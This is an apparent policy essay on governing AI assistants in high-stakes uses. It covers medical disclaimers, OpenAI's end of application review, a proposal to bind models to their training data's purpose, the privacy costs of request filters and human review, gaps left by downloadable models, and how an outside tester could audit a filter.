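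The explicit disclaimer has become rare in some tests, but advice to see a doctor has not. The 2026 papers mostly tested models from 2025 or earlier, so they cannot show whether today's assistants still give that advice.

It is also uncertain how much these messages protect people. Reis and colleagues cite one study in which disclaimers had little effect on behaviour and another in which they made people more likely to contact a professional. A warning is most useful if it appears when the answer is risky. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, DeepSeek R1's disclaimers were almost uncorrelated with how often its answers were potentially harmful, so a reader could not have used them to tell dangerous advice from good advice.

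Stronger controls have disappeared too. OpenAI once reviewed its customers' applications before they could launch. In October 2022 it let developers launch without waiting for approval. In November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, it also stopped requiring them to register and relied on monitoring instead. Reviewing each of the many applications that followed would have been hard, but OpenAI didn't need a regulator's permission to end the reviews.

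### Binding a model to its purpose

A legal limit would be harder for a company to drop. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, propose restricting the training, use and transfer of a model to the purposes for which its training data was collected. The idea comes from data protection law, which requires an organisation to state why it collects personal data and bars it from later using the data for an incompatible purpose.

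In the main example, a university hospital trains a model to detect depression from the voices of psychiatric patients who volunteered to help improve treatment. An insurer then obtains the model and uses it on recordings of people who phone to apply for a policy. If the model contains only anonymous data, European data protection law does not restrict the transfer. The law does apply when the insurer analyses an applicant's voice, but applicants may have to consent to this to get insurance.

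The proposal would work in stages:

1. Anyone who trains or reuses a model checks that its purpose is compatible with the purpose of the training data.
2. They assess which other uses the model could serve, including uses they do not intend.
3. If any of these is high-risk, they register the model in a public database.
4. A public authority decides whether they may release the model for download. It can require "hosted access" instead, which means that the developer keeps the model and lets others use it only for compatible purposes.

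This differs from the AI Act's rules on intended purpose, because the limit would stay with the model when someone sold it or built it into a larger system. *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024), a German version of the argument, explains why this matters. A model that predicts hepatitis B could become a hidden part of hiring software that outputs only "invite" or "reject". Rejected applicants could hardly prove that the software had used a prediction about their health.

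Unlike the depression model, a general-purpose model has no single clear purpose. Its training text may include recipes, court judgments and arguments on internet forums, which people wrote for many different reasons. If the rule counted those original purposes, a developer could hardly train the model lawfully. If the developer could instead declare that it had collected the text "to train a model for any task", the rule would limit nothing. Data protection law requires purposes to be specific, so a similar standard would probably rule out such a declaration.

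A possible compromise is to register a list of purposes, such as writing, translation and programming, that excludes hiring. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier expect very large models and those built into office software to need registration, so their procedure does not assume that every model has a single use. *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) argued that stating purposes in advance can work for AI but needs additional measures where use is hard to limit in practice. For a chat assistant, those measures would have to include checking requests, so the filter would still be needed.

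Purpose limitation also addresses a different problem from the wrong dose. It would stop an insurer from reusing patients' data against other people. If a developer had registered medical advice as a purpose, the rule would permit the parent's question but do nothing to make the answer correct.

### Privacy and people with nobody else to ask

A filter has to process every message, including messages about illness, debt or a failing marriage, but so does the model. An automatic filter also need not store messages or show them to anyone, so using one to trigger warnings and follow-up questions is reasonable. Human checks are much more intrusive, and people might stop asking embarrassing questions if they knew that a stranger could read them. In the example, employees would read 29,300 conversations a day, about two thirds of which would not be high-stakes. Verified accounts require less reading,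 but users have to give up some anonymity.

Refusals would most harm people who can't easily reach a professional. Reis and colleagues cite a survey in which people without regular primary care were particularly likely to ask chatbots for medical advice. A parent who can't afford to call a private doctor after a refusal might guess the dose. This is a strong objection to refusing whole subjects, but not to refusing the few requests that are dangerous however well the model answers them. For most health questions, a careful answer and a clear referral protect people better than a refusal does.

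### Requests and models that filters miss

The 95% catch rate in the example depends on the text of a request revealing its stakes, which a request to multiply 15 by 12 does not do. Suppose the stakes are visible in only 7,000 of the 10,000 high-stakes requests, and the filter treats the other 3,000 like ordinary ones. The filter would catch about 6,700 and miss about 3,300 instead of 500.

The provider can reduce this number by considering the whole conversation, since a parent may have mentioned the fever earlier. It can also ask the user what an answer is for. But an employer who wants to avoid a review can leave out that the CVs belong to real applicants, so duties on the employer remain necessary.

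Downloadable models are a larger gap. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can remove any filter, and the developer never sees the requests. This weakens verified access in particular, because a criminal whom one company refuses can look for a capable model to download. It matters less for the parent, who is more likely to open a popular assistant than to install a model. Hosted access would close part of the gap for new models, but an authority could not recall models people had already downloaded. Hosted access would also make independent research harder, although Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would let researchers examine the hosted models.

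### Private companies and public tiers

Under their usage policies, Anthropic and OpenAI decide which uses count as high-stakes, who deserves an exception and when the rules change. OpenAI lists fourteen updates to its policies since February 2021. The companies have a financial interest in these decisions, since strict filters annoy customers and human review costs money. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that a democratically legitimate institution should decide which purposes are acceptable.

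The companies' rules do have advantages. Anthropic's list includes medical and legal advice to individuals, which Annex III does not cover as such, and a company can add a new danger to its list much faster than the EU can amend a law. In the best division of work, legislators would define the high-stakes areas, set a minimum standard for recognising them and state what must happen when a filter flags a request. Providers would build the filters, because they have the requests and the technical knowledge.

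An outside tester could then check the filter without reading anyone's conversations. The tester would write 1,000 realistic high-stakes requests, send them through ordinary accounts and count how many the filter missed. A filter that catches 95% should miss about 50, so 100 misses would be clear evidence that it was below standard. The law would have to stop providers from suspending testers' accounts and require them to show testers which requests the filter had flagged.
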